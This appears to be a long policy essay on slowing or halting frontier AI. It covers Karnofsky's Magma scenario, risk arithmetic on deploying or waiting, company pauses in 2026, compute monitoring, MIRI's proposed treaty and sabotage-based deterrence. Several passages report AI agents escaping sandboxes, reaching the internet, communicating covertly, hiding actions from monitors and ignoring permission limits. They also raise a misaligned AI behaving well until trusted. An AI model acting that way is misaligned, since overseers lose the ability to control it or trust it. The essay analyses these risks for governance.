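In 2022 Karnofsky worked through this choice for an imaginary company called Magma, a name he took from Ajeya Cotra. He assumed a world much like the present one. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, and it has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. He also imagined an International AI Agency (IAIA) that tracks advanced AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private charity to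 a body backed by a treaty. Its power comes mainly from governments respecting its advice.

Karnofsky assumes that both organisations act well and trust each other. He chose this optimistic setting to explore what might be possible, and he accepts that a real company and agency could end up as opponents. He divides the story into three phases with blurred boundaries.

In the first phase, nobody has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works mainly on alignment. It also improves its security against both thieves and its own systems, and looks for agreements with other companies. For example, rivals that owned shares in Magma would have less reason to mind if it finished first. IAIA monitors projects, spreads safety methods and puts pressure on careless developers. It could endorse careful companies, which would help them recruit, and suppliers of computing power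 might give those companies priority.

The second phase begins when Magma can be confident that some of its systems are very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but less careful developers may soon deploy misaligned ones. Waiting is now harder to justify because Magma's systems can reduce inaction risk by repairing software and looking for signs of rogue AI. IAIA could require every system above a certain level of ability to do as well in alignment tests as one built with the best known methods. It might also reserve Magma's most useful products for countries that accept monitoring. Magma keeps building stronger systems to stay ahead, so it faces action risk again with each generation.

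In the third phase, there is very little risk that anyone will deploy a misaligned system, but people may still use obedient systems to seize power. Karnofsky would prefer to leave existing governments in place, but he considers a case in which several groups are close to permanent world dominance. In that case, Magma might help a beneficial coalition prevail while IAIA tried to negotiate a settlement. This raises the same problem of trust as a pivotal act, because a private company would be helping to choose who rules the world.

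### Six kinds of measure

*Racing through a minefield* describes six kinds of action that careful companies and governments can take. Karnofsky does not expect commercial incentives to produce enough such action.

| Measure | What it involves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Building systems with limited aims, having AI systems check one another, and examining their internal workings | A system can be safe enough to sell without being safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. |
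| Threat assessment | Measuring how dangerous systems are, and demonstrating it to other people | Watching a system in ordinary use may reveal nothing. |
| Avoiding races | Agreements to collaborate on safety, or mergers | Competition law may forbid them. |
| Selective information sharing | Publishing safety methods, showing dangerous abilities to a few people, and keeping weights secret | Keeping out a government's hackers takes far more security than a business normally needs. |
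| Global monitoring | Finding dangerous projects anywhere in the world and stopping them | Governments may have to act on limited information. |
| Defensive deployment | Using safe systems promptly to guard against dangerous ones | The developer must first be confident that its systems are safe. |

These measures can work against each other. A frightening demonstration might persuade a government to regulate AI, but it might also show a careless company what is possible and make it hurry. Karnofsky would share such information only with cautious actors. He leaves open how to decide who is cautious, and a company will be tempted to count its friends as cautious.

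Threat assessment may also fail when it matters most. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky suggested that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Until then, researchers would have no bad behaviour to show anyone.

### The last resort

Karnofsky says all this could go wrong if alignment does not hold in stronger systems, if attack is easier than defence, or if careless developers overtake Magma. IAIA might then have to ask governments to suppress dangerous AI projects worldwide by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and threats of military action. Magma could support the request, and its systems could help detect violations. Karnofsky wants the people who make the request to already know the governments well, because an alarmed government might respond by deploying the most advanced AI it could.

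He can also imagine a case for Magma to deploy a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, if others are about to deploy systems that are even more likely to cause one. He calls this a true last resort and would set a high bar for it, since anyone in Magma's position might be biased towards thinking that the world is better off if they act first.

These measures are as drastic as many pivotal acts. The main difference is that an agency with some public standing asks governments to act, so a laboratory does not decide alone. Without the agency, this difference disappears. In 2022 Karnofsky thought that people should start preparing for something like IAIA, but that it was too early to push for an actual regulator.

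### Deploy now, or wait six months?

This example uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. Suppose that deploying Magma's system today carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Six more months of safety work would cut the risk to 2 per cent, but a rival has a 30 per cent chance of deploying first during those months, with a system that carries a 15 per cent risk.

If Magma waits, the total risk is

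(0.3 × 15%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 5.9%.

If deploying now reliably stops the rival, the total risk is only 5 per cent, so Magma should deploy. Small changes to the assumptions reverse this conclusion.

| Assumptions | Risk if Magma deploys now | Risk if Magma waits |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 5.9% |
| The rival's system carries a 10% risk | 5% | 4.4% |
| Deploying now stops the rival only half the time | 7.1% | 5.9% |
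| Deploying now does not stop the rival, and makes it 40% likely to deploy | 10.7% | 5.9% |

With the original figures for risk, deploying is the better choice only if it stops the rival at least 79 per cent of the time. Most product launches would stop a rival far less often. Selling a system to customers does not prevent another company from finishing its own, and may encourage investors to fund that company. To stop the rival, Magma's system would have to do something more specific, such as helping a government detect and close the dangerous project, or strengthening the world's defences so much that the rival's system could do little harm. A developer that cites inaction risk as a reason to deploy should therefore be able to explain how deploying would reduce that risk.

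The value of waiting depends on what Magma can learn. Its 5 per cent risk might come from a 10 per cent chance that its alignment method has a hidden flaw, combined with a 50 per cent chance that a flawed system causes a catastrophe. Tests that catch six flaws in ten would cut the risk to 2 per cent, provided that Magma holds back any system found to be flawed. If the system can hide the flaw from every test, waiting leaves Magma's own risk at 5 per cent, and the total risk of waiting rises to 8 per cent. That would favour deploying sooner, but anyone who distrusts the tests that much should also doubt the 5 per cent estimate.

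Magma is a poor judge of several of these numbers. It knows its own precautions in detail and its rivals' mostly by rumour, and it will make more money if it deploys. If its system's true risk is 6 per cent instead of 5, Magma should wait. The rival may be making the same calculation about Magma. If two equally careful companies each believe that the other is reckless, both may deploy at a 5 per cent risk, for a combined risk of almost 10 per cent. If both had waited until their risk was 2 per cent, the combined risk would have been about 4 per cent.

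### How good are Magma's chances?

Two analysts extended Karnofsky's scenario in 2022 and estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. One estimated 25 per cent (range 10 to 50) and the other 56 per cent (range 42 to 78). The more pessimistic analyst estimated that doubling the effort to reduce the danger would change the risk by only 3 per cent of its size, or about two percentage points, while the other estimated a change of 0.4 per cent of its size. These figures are personal judgements, mainly useful for showing how much two people can disagree after working through the same scenario together.

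More practically, they suggest that Magma should not assume its own system is the one to deploy. Alignment depends partly on luck, so a company that invests less in safety may sometimes build the safer system. Suppose Magma has a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that people could trust with the future, and a rival has a 4 per cent chance. If Magma had a perfect test, it would learn nine times out of ten that it had failed, and it should then prefer to let the rival try. They therefore favour agreements under which companies jointly deploy whichever system is best aligned, whoever built it. If outsiders ran the tests, such an agreement would also reduce bias. It would be hard to keep, because the company with the second-best system would have to give up a great deal of money and prestige.

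*Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025), from Redwood Research, also advises an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Its plan involves more racing at the start. Magma should build stronger systems aggressively until AI substantially speeds up AI research, and spend most of its safety budget before then on preparation. After that, the company might safely hand research over to AI, help to bring about a long co-ordinated pause, or give up its place in the race. The plan's advantage is that the company has the strongest systems when they are most useful for safety. However, it relies on managers to change course just when their systems have become most valuable.

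Karnofsky has become more hopeful about the outcome, even though he told 80,000 Hours that humanity was handling AI about as badly as it could. He gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if humanity continued to be reckless. He thinks the first AIs of roughly human ability may do useful work under fairly simple precautions, even if somewhat misaligned. A few months of this could provide millions of years' worth of human labour for safety research. For example, AIs doing the work of four million people would provide a million years' worth in three months.

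He still wishes AI would advance more slowly. But he expects that if everyone who shared his fears left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take over the money and much of the talent. He also sees no way to make the risk low without government policy. In the meantime, he wants careful companies to stay competitive and keep the alignment tax small. The 2026 record is a test of how much they will give up for safety.

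### Promises to pause

Karnofsky hoped in 2022 that leading companies would promise not to build or deploy systems that failed certain safety tests. He hoped that newer companies would then feel pressure to do the same, and that governments would eventually turn the promises into regulations and treaties. Several companies now have written safety policies of this general kind, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

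Writing the rule in advance should reduce bias, because the company chooses it before knowing exactly what it will have to give up. But a company can rewrite its own rule. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), from the news site Semafor, reports that Anthropic did so in February, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

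This rule follows the logic of inaction risk. In the worked example, waiting is a bad choice if a more dangerous rival is likely to deploy first, and a company without a lead is in roughly that position. But if three evenly matched companies all adopted the rule, they would all continue, even if each thought the next system was too dangerous. The rule also gives a company a financial reason to believe that its lead is small.

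### What companies did in 2026

The first large test came in August, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This stage of training improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

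Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that OpenAI's coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external hacking tests. It had discovered its own models' break-ins in July, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's example influenced these decisions. Two companies may slow down at the same time simply because both have had accidents.

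OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was its second pause in three months. During the pause, which lasted 11 days, until 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with each other when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, and says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

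This is some of the best evidence that a short pause can reduce action risk, since OpenAI found and closed specific routes by which a dangerous system might have escaped. There is no good way to tell how many such routes remained. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

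Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Anthropic had trained the model earlier, so the release is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was slowing its training. But customers could buy a stronger model from a competitor while OpenAI was repairing its systems.

OpenAI also shelved a planned release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had meant to release in October, did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI had already been worried by similar persistence in another model, designed for long tasks, which often looked for a way around restrictions when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Shelving a model does not remove the risks of internal use and theft.

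### A delay without an accident

All of these decisions except Anthropic's February revision followed an incident or a worrying test result. Karnofsky's Magma is supposed to slow down earlier, because after an accident it may be too late. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Anthropic then went further than its revised policy required. It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

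Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model. The delay is to last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wants to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, and is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

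*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay according to which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Real companies may have less time than Magma, the imaginary company in Karnofsky's scenario, which had at least six months to prepare and whose chances the two analysts put at 25 and 56 per cent.

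Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practice partly because it helps them recruit. He tells people who accept a job at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI did match Anthropic's September promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. However, thezvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the access has been less complete than the companies promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Postponing a model is a much bigger sacrifice than admitting an evaluator, so OpenAI's response is limited evidence that rivals would copy the delay. By early December, rivals had also had only a few days to respond to the delay.

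Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to notice this in time, or to stop if it did. The worked example has the same difficulty, because the people who estimate Magma's action risk would lose most from a high estimate. Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time in November, so it now has more investors to satisfy. Losing six weeks is a real sacrifice, so it is better evidence of good faith than a promise, but it falls far short of showing that the company would stop indefinitely.

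Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. One of them concerns the use of AI to build stronger AI, the kind of internal deployment that worries many people most. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, with an exception for safety work, but Anthropic has introduced a wait of only 14 days for itself. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

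## Can many actors together keep dangerous systems from being deployed?

Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. A law could impose a longer one on every company in a country, and an agreement between countries could extend it to their rivals abroad. Whether the enforcer is a regulator, an alliance or something like Karnofsky's imaginary monitoring agency, it has four tasks:

1. Detect a dangerous project, even if its owners are hiding it.
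2. Judge that the project is dangerous, early enough to act.
3. Halt it, even if its owners refuse to stop.
4. Keep doing all this as the technology gets cheaper and more people can afford it.

Failures in the first three tasks compound. Suppose a group of governments detects nine in ten dangerous projects, correctly judges nine in ten of those to be dangerous, and then halts nine in ten of the ones it has judged dangerous. It stops about 73 per cent of all dangerous projects, so more than a quarter go ahead. The fourth task determines whether the group can do as well the following year.

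### Monitoring computing power

Most proposals start with computing power because it is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. People can share an idea for a better algorithm by email, but training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few factories can make.

Governments would first have to agree on a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, defines this as the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. It is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments would also have to decide which chips to track. The survey covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether anyone could break the rules with consumer graphics cards.

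The next step is to find the chips. Manufacturers could register new ones as they leave the factory, but many are already in use. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest combining sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

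Inspectors then need to know who is using the chips and for what. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes several checks that could help, including inspecting data centres by video and comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business. A newer idea is to audit how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. These checks are meant for American export controls, but the paper argues that using them there would test them for a later treaty.

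Visiting a data centre is the most direct check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers inspections possible today, but they need many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest kind of audit it discusses would add surprise visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant checks for deception. The researchers who proposed that standard say it is not yet feasible.

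Another approach is to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection through which a whole cluster of chips communicates, instead of each chip separately. Inspectors could use the record to check the operator's account of its activities.

That would not help them find an undeclared data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such hidden capacity "dark compute" and considers whether a state could put it on the seabed. It is unclear whether anyone could build underwater on the scale that frontier training requires. A smaller cluster might be easier to hide in an ordinary-looking warehouse than underwater, and smaller clusters matter more as training becomes more efficient.

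Even complete records of computing power would only identify the projects large enough to deserve a closer look. Somebody would still have to test the models to learn whether they were dangerous. Ideally, governments would agree in advance on a red line, meaning a level of ability or a kind of activity that triggers a response. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work. One, who used to work at a frontier company, called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said that the more concrete a line is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about.

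A compute threshold has much the same strengths and weaknesses. Two governments can agree on how many operations went into training a model even if they disagree about whether it is scheming.

### How quickly does a threshold wear out?

Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. If a certain capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after four years it takes

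10^26 ÷ 3^4 = 10^26 ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10^24.

The estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, and it is very uncertain. Their 95 per cent range for the time the requirement takes to halve is about 5 to 14 months. The table applies both ends of that range to the same example.

| Time from now | If the requirement halves every 14 months | If it falls threefold a year | If it halves every 5 months |
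|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 4 years | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 6 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

After six years, the fastest and slowest columns differ by a factor of about 600. A regulator could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but it would have to monitor more and more people. If the trend continued, home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

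Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A similar invention could make a threshold obsolete before regulators knew about it. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, and AI systems that do research might speed up the trend. The past average is therefore a reason to expect thresholds to become obsolete, but it is a poor guide to when that will happen.

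### What nuclear inspectors could see

Supporters of an AI treaty often cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, installs cameras, studies satellite images and takes environmental samples, which can reveal tiny traces of uranium or plutonium.

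These methods worked best on material that countries had declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a site the inspectors were visiting. Design work was also hard to detect, since it needs only scientists and computers.

AI chips resemble nuclear material in that they are scarce, come from a few suppliers, and in large numbers need buildings and power lines that satellites can photograph. But chips leave no radioactive traces, and the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A thief can also copy a finished model, unlike a bomb. And the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold every year, so a limit on computing power would have to be lowered repeatedly to stay effective. Nuclear inspectors have never had to deal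 with a threshold that changes so fast, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall at that rate.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably prevented some states from building nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived these failures. If one misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed completely. Someone who expects people to recover from most AI disasters could reasonably call that record a success.

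### MIRI's proposed halt

Scher and his co-authors, of MIRI's technical governance team, have drafted an agreement that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would run it. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit others later. The two would also need to bring in the rest of the world. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

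The draft's main limits are as follows:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips in one place | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify | Banned |

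The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, an unmonitored group of 16 would reach the lower training limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. So the rule on chips would slow illegal training but not prevent it.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the limit allows. The draft would let people keep using existing models, and it makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

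The ban on research is the most controversial part of the draft, but its compute limits would soon stop working without it. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would fit under the upper limit in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues call the ban unfortunate but necessary. They think governments could enforce it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that developers used only permitted methods in approved training, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of secret research.

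If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. It could then go as far as disrupting the country's AI project. The restrictions would end once conditions were safe enough, perhaps after alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in their field.

This is the most complete answer yet drafted to the four tasks. It also bans large training runs without requiring proof that any particular one is dangerous, which avoids much of the problem of judgement.

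The main weakness of the proposed halt is that governments do not want it. Scher and colleagues concede this and propose starting with smaller measures that build confidence. They also admit that a halt would forgo useful technology, give up America's lead, risk exposing secrets during inspections, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They consider abuse of power a greater danger in the present race, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

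The draft may also be getting out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that if somebody has already trained a system that can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be much more intrusive. The agents that found new alignment methods in August 2026 were closer to that point than the draft assumes, though they were not fully automated researchers. Finally, the agreement would leave most chips in place, so there might be little warning if a country decided to break it openly. Destroying the chips would lengthen the warning to perhaps a decade, but it would also end today's AI services.

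### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival proposal initially requires no trust or signed agreements between countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage its project before it was finished. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek such control. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but a state practising MAIM would attack first to stop the project from succeeding.

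The threats would increase in steps. A state might first secretly corrupt a rival's training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. The main red line would be AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". States would also discuss where the red lines were, avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals became alarmed, and gradually accept inspections.

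Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give reasons to think that sabotage would work: frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's, although North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons.

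MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that states could tell when a rival had crossed the threshold for an attack. Any model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, so a company could approach full automation of that research in many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. A state that waited for unmistakable evidence might have very little time left to act. Inspections would help, but to get them, a state would have to make threats over activities it could not yet see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of MAIM admit.

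MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last undamaged one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 per cent of the chips in a two-year AI project, the rest could finish the work about three months late. If saboteurs struck every six months and destroyed three months' work each time, the project would take 42 months instead of 24. Sabotage would stop the project for good only if each attack undid all the progress made since the previous one.

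Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful, because a state under threat has to spend money on protection and may choose safer methods of development to avoid provoking an attack. They also say that in most forecasts an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They argue that red lines need not be exact, because American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack on the power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested that red line.

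The comparison with the power grid isn't very reassuring, because the gradual automation of a laboratory is easier to miss than a national blackout. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect the break-in to its own agents. A foreign government would have known less than OpenAI, and might have had to decide whether an accident was an attack.

Better security could also make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence as a way to slow both sides down, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike. MAIM also conflicts with the ordinary safety advice that companies should protect their weights from theft, because it relies on rivals being able to break in.

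Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create most of these risks with or without a policy of deterrence. That is a fair reply to critics who offer no alternative, but it doesn't show that deterrence would prevent the race.

### Acts or processes?

MIRI's agreement is a pivotal process in Critch's sense, since many institutions would carry it out in stages and none of them would need AGI. It might feel different to a country outside the agreement, because two superpowers would have written the rules and could destroy that country's data centres for breaking them.

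Under MAIM, a single government could decide to attack, which makes the method look much more like a pivotal act. But one attack would not end the acute risk period, because people would rebuild. Yudkowsky gave the same reason when a reader suggested destroying the world's chip factories. Deterrence would become part of a pivotal process only if it led to lasting inspections and limits. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will, because they think states will not accept verification without a strong reason.

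The two designs are therefore more similar than they look. MIRI's coalition would keep sabotage as a last resort, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI also suggests moving the red line for deterrence back to something easier to see, such as the construction of chip factories or very large data centres. The main disagreement is about order. MIRI wants an agreement first, with force against those who break it, while Hendrycks and his colleagues expect threats to come first and produce the agreement.

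MIRI's design seems safer, because inspectors working under agreed rules would have better information than spies and could settle a misunderstanding before anyone attacked. But it is also much harder to start. Governments would need reliable inspection methods under either design, so developing them is worthwhile.

### What exists in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests on a model, fine the developer and, if necessary, order it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

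This covers all four tasks to some extent, since the Commission can also change the threshold. But the Act generally exempts research before a model goes on the market, and it excludes military systems. A recall ordered by the Commission would not bring back copies of an open-weight model.

American states have focused on making developers disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The last duty matters because internal use is otherwise hard to see. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours. Neither state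 has a regulator that can stop a training run if it judges the model too dangerous.

The federal government prefers voluntary measures. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets officials examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that commits the companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside audits and board oversight.

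Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the accord. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, it seems to have no legal force. Trump created a task force the following week, but nothing published by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord, and he has ruled out federal regulation. The task force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

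The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also started to talk. After a September summit, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one refers to "AI". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly.

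An incident channel depends on the information that reaches it. The China specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to contact each other about. The Australian government's long wait to hear about the Medicare breach shows that news of an incident can be slow to reach even one government.

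Some of the pressure for more has come from the companies themselves. In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, co-ordination between companies on the pace of progress, and co-operation between countries. Altman and Musk supported his call. Only the first step has produced much so far, and the evaluators have had less access than the companies promised.

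The table compares these measures with the two proposals.

| Measure | Detect | Judge | Halt | Keep up as costs fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers notify the Commission | The Commission can test models | Yes, within the European market | The Commission can change the threshold |
| California and New York laws | Developers report incidents and some risks | Mostly up to the developer | No | Lawmakers can update the rules |
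| White House accord | Auditors check companies that signed | Companies and their auditors | Only if the company agrees | No provision |
| US–China dialogue | Each side may warn the other | The two sides may share testing methods | No | No provision |
| Amodei's three steps | Evaluators work inside companies | Evaluators advise | Only if companies or governments agree | Depends on the third step |
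| MIRI's agreement (proposed) | Inspectors and intelligence agencies track chips | Fixed limits replace most judgement | Yes, by force if necessary | Research ban and adjustable limits |
| Deterrence by sabotage (proposed) | Spies, and perhaps inspectors later | Each state decides for itself | Delays more than it stops | Harder as projects get smaller |

No current law or agreement can expose or stop a secret project in a country whose government doesn't want to find it. Detection has improved most, because several laws and agreements now require or encourage companies to report what they know. Outside the European market, halting a dangerous project still depends mainly on the developer.

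### The case against slowing down

Many people think governments should not try to do more. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he wants the new task force to keep America in the lead. There is a serious worry behind this position: if the United States slows down and China does not, the most powerful systems may belong to a government that Americans trust even less than they trust their own companies.

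A second objection is that the danger is hard to measure, while the benefits of AI are large and immediate. When governments negotiated over nuclear weapons, they could count warheads and estimate how many people each would kill. Nobody can do the same for a misaligned AI that may not exist yet and that, in theory, would hide its intentions. On this view, comparisons with technologies that countries have largely given up, such as human cloning, are misleading, because a country would gain little by breaking a ban on cloning but might gain a great deal by breaking one on AI. Some opponents would prefer to build reliable AI quickly and use it against any system that got out of control.

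Enforcement also has drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions would become increasingly intrusive, a concern that is hard to dismiss given how quickly thresholds become outdated. Even Amodei, who wants a slower pace, considers a complete halt undesirable.

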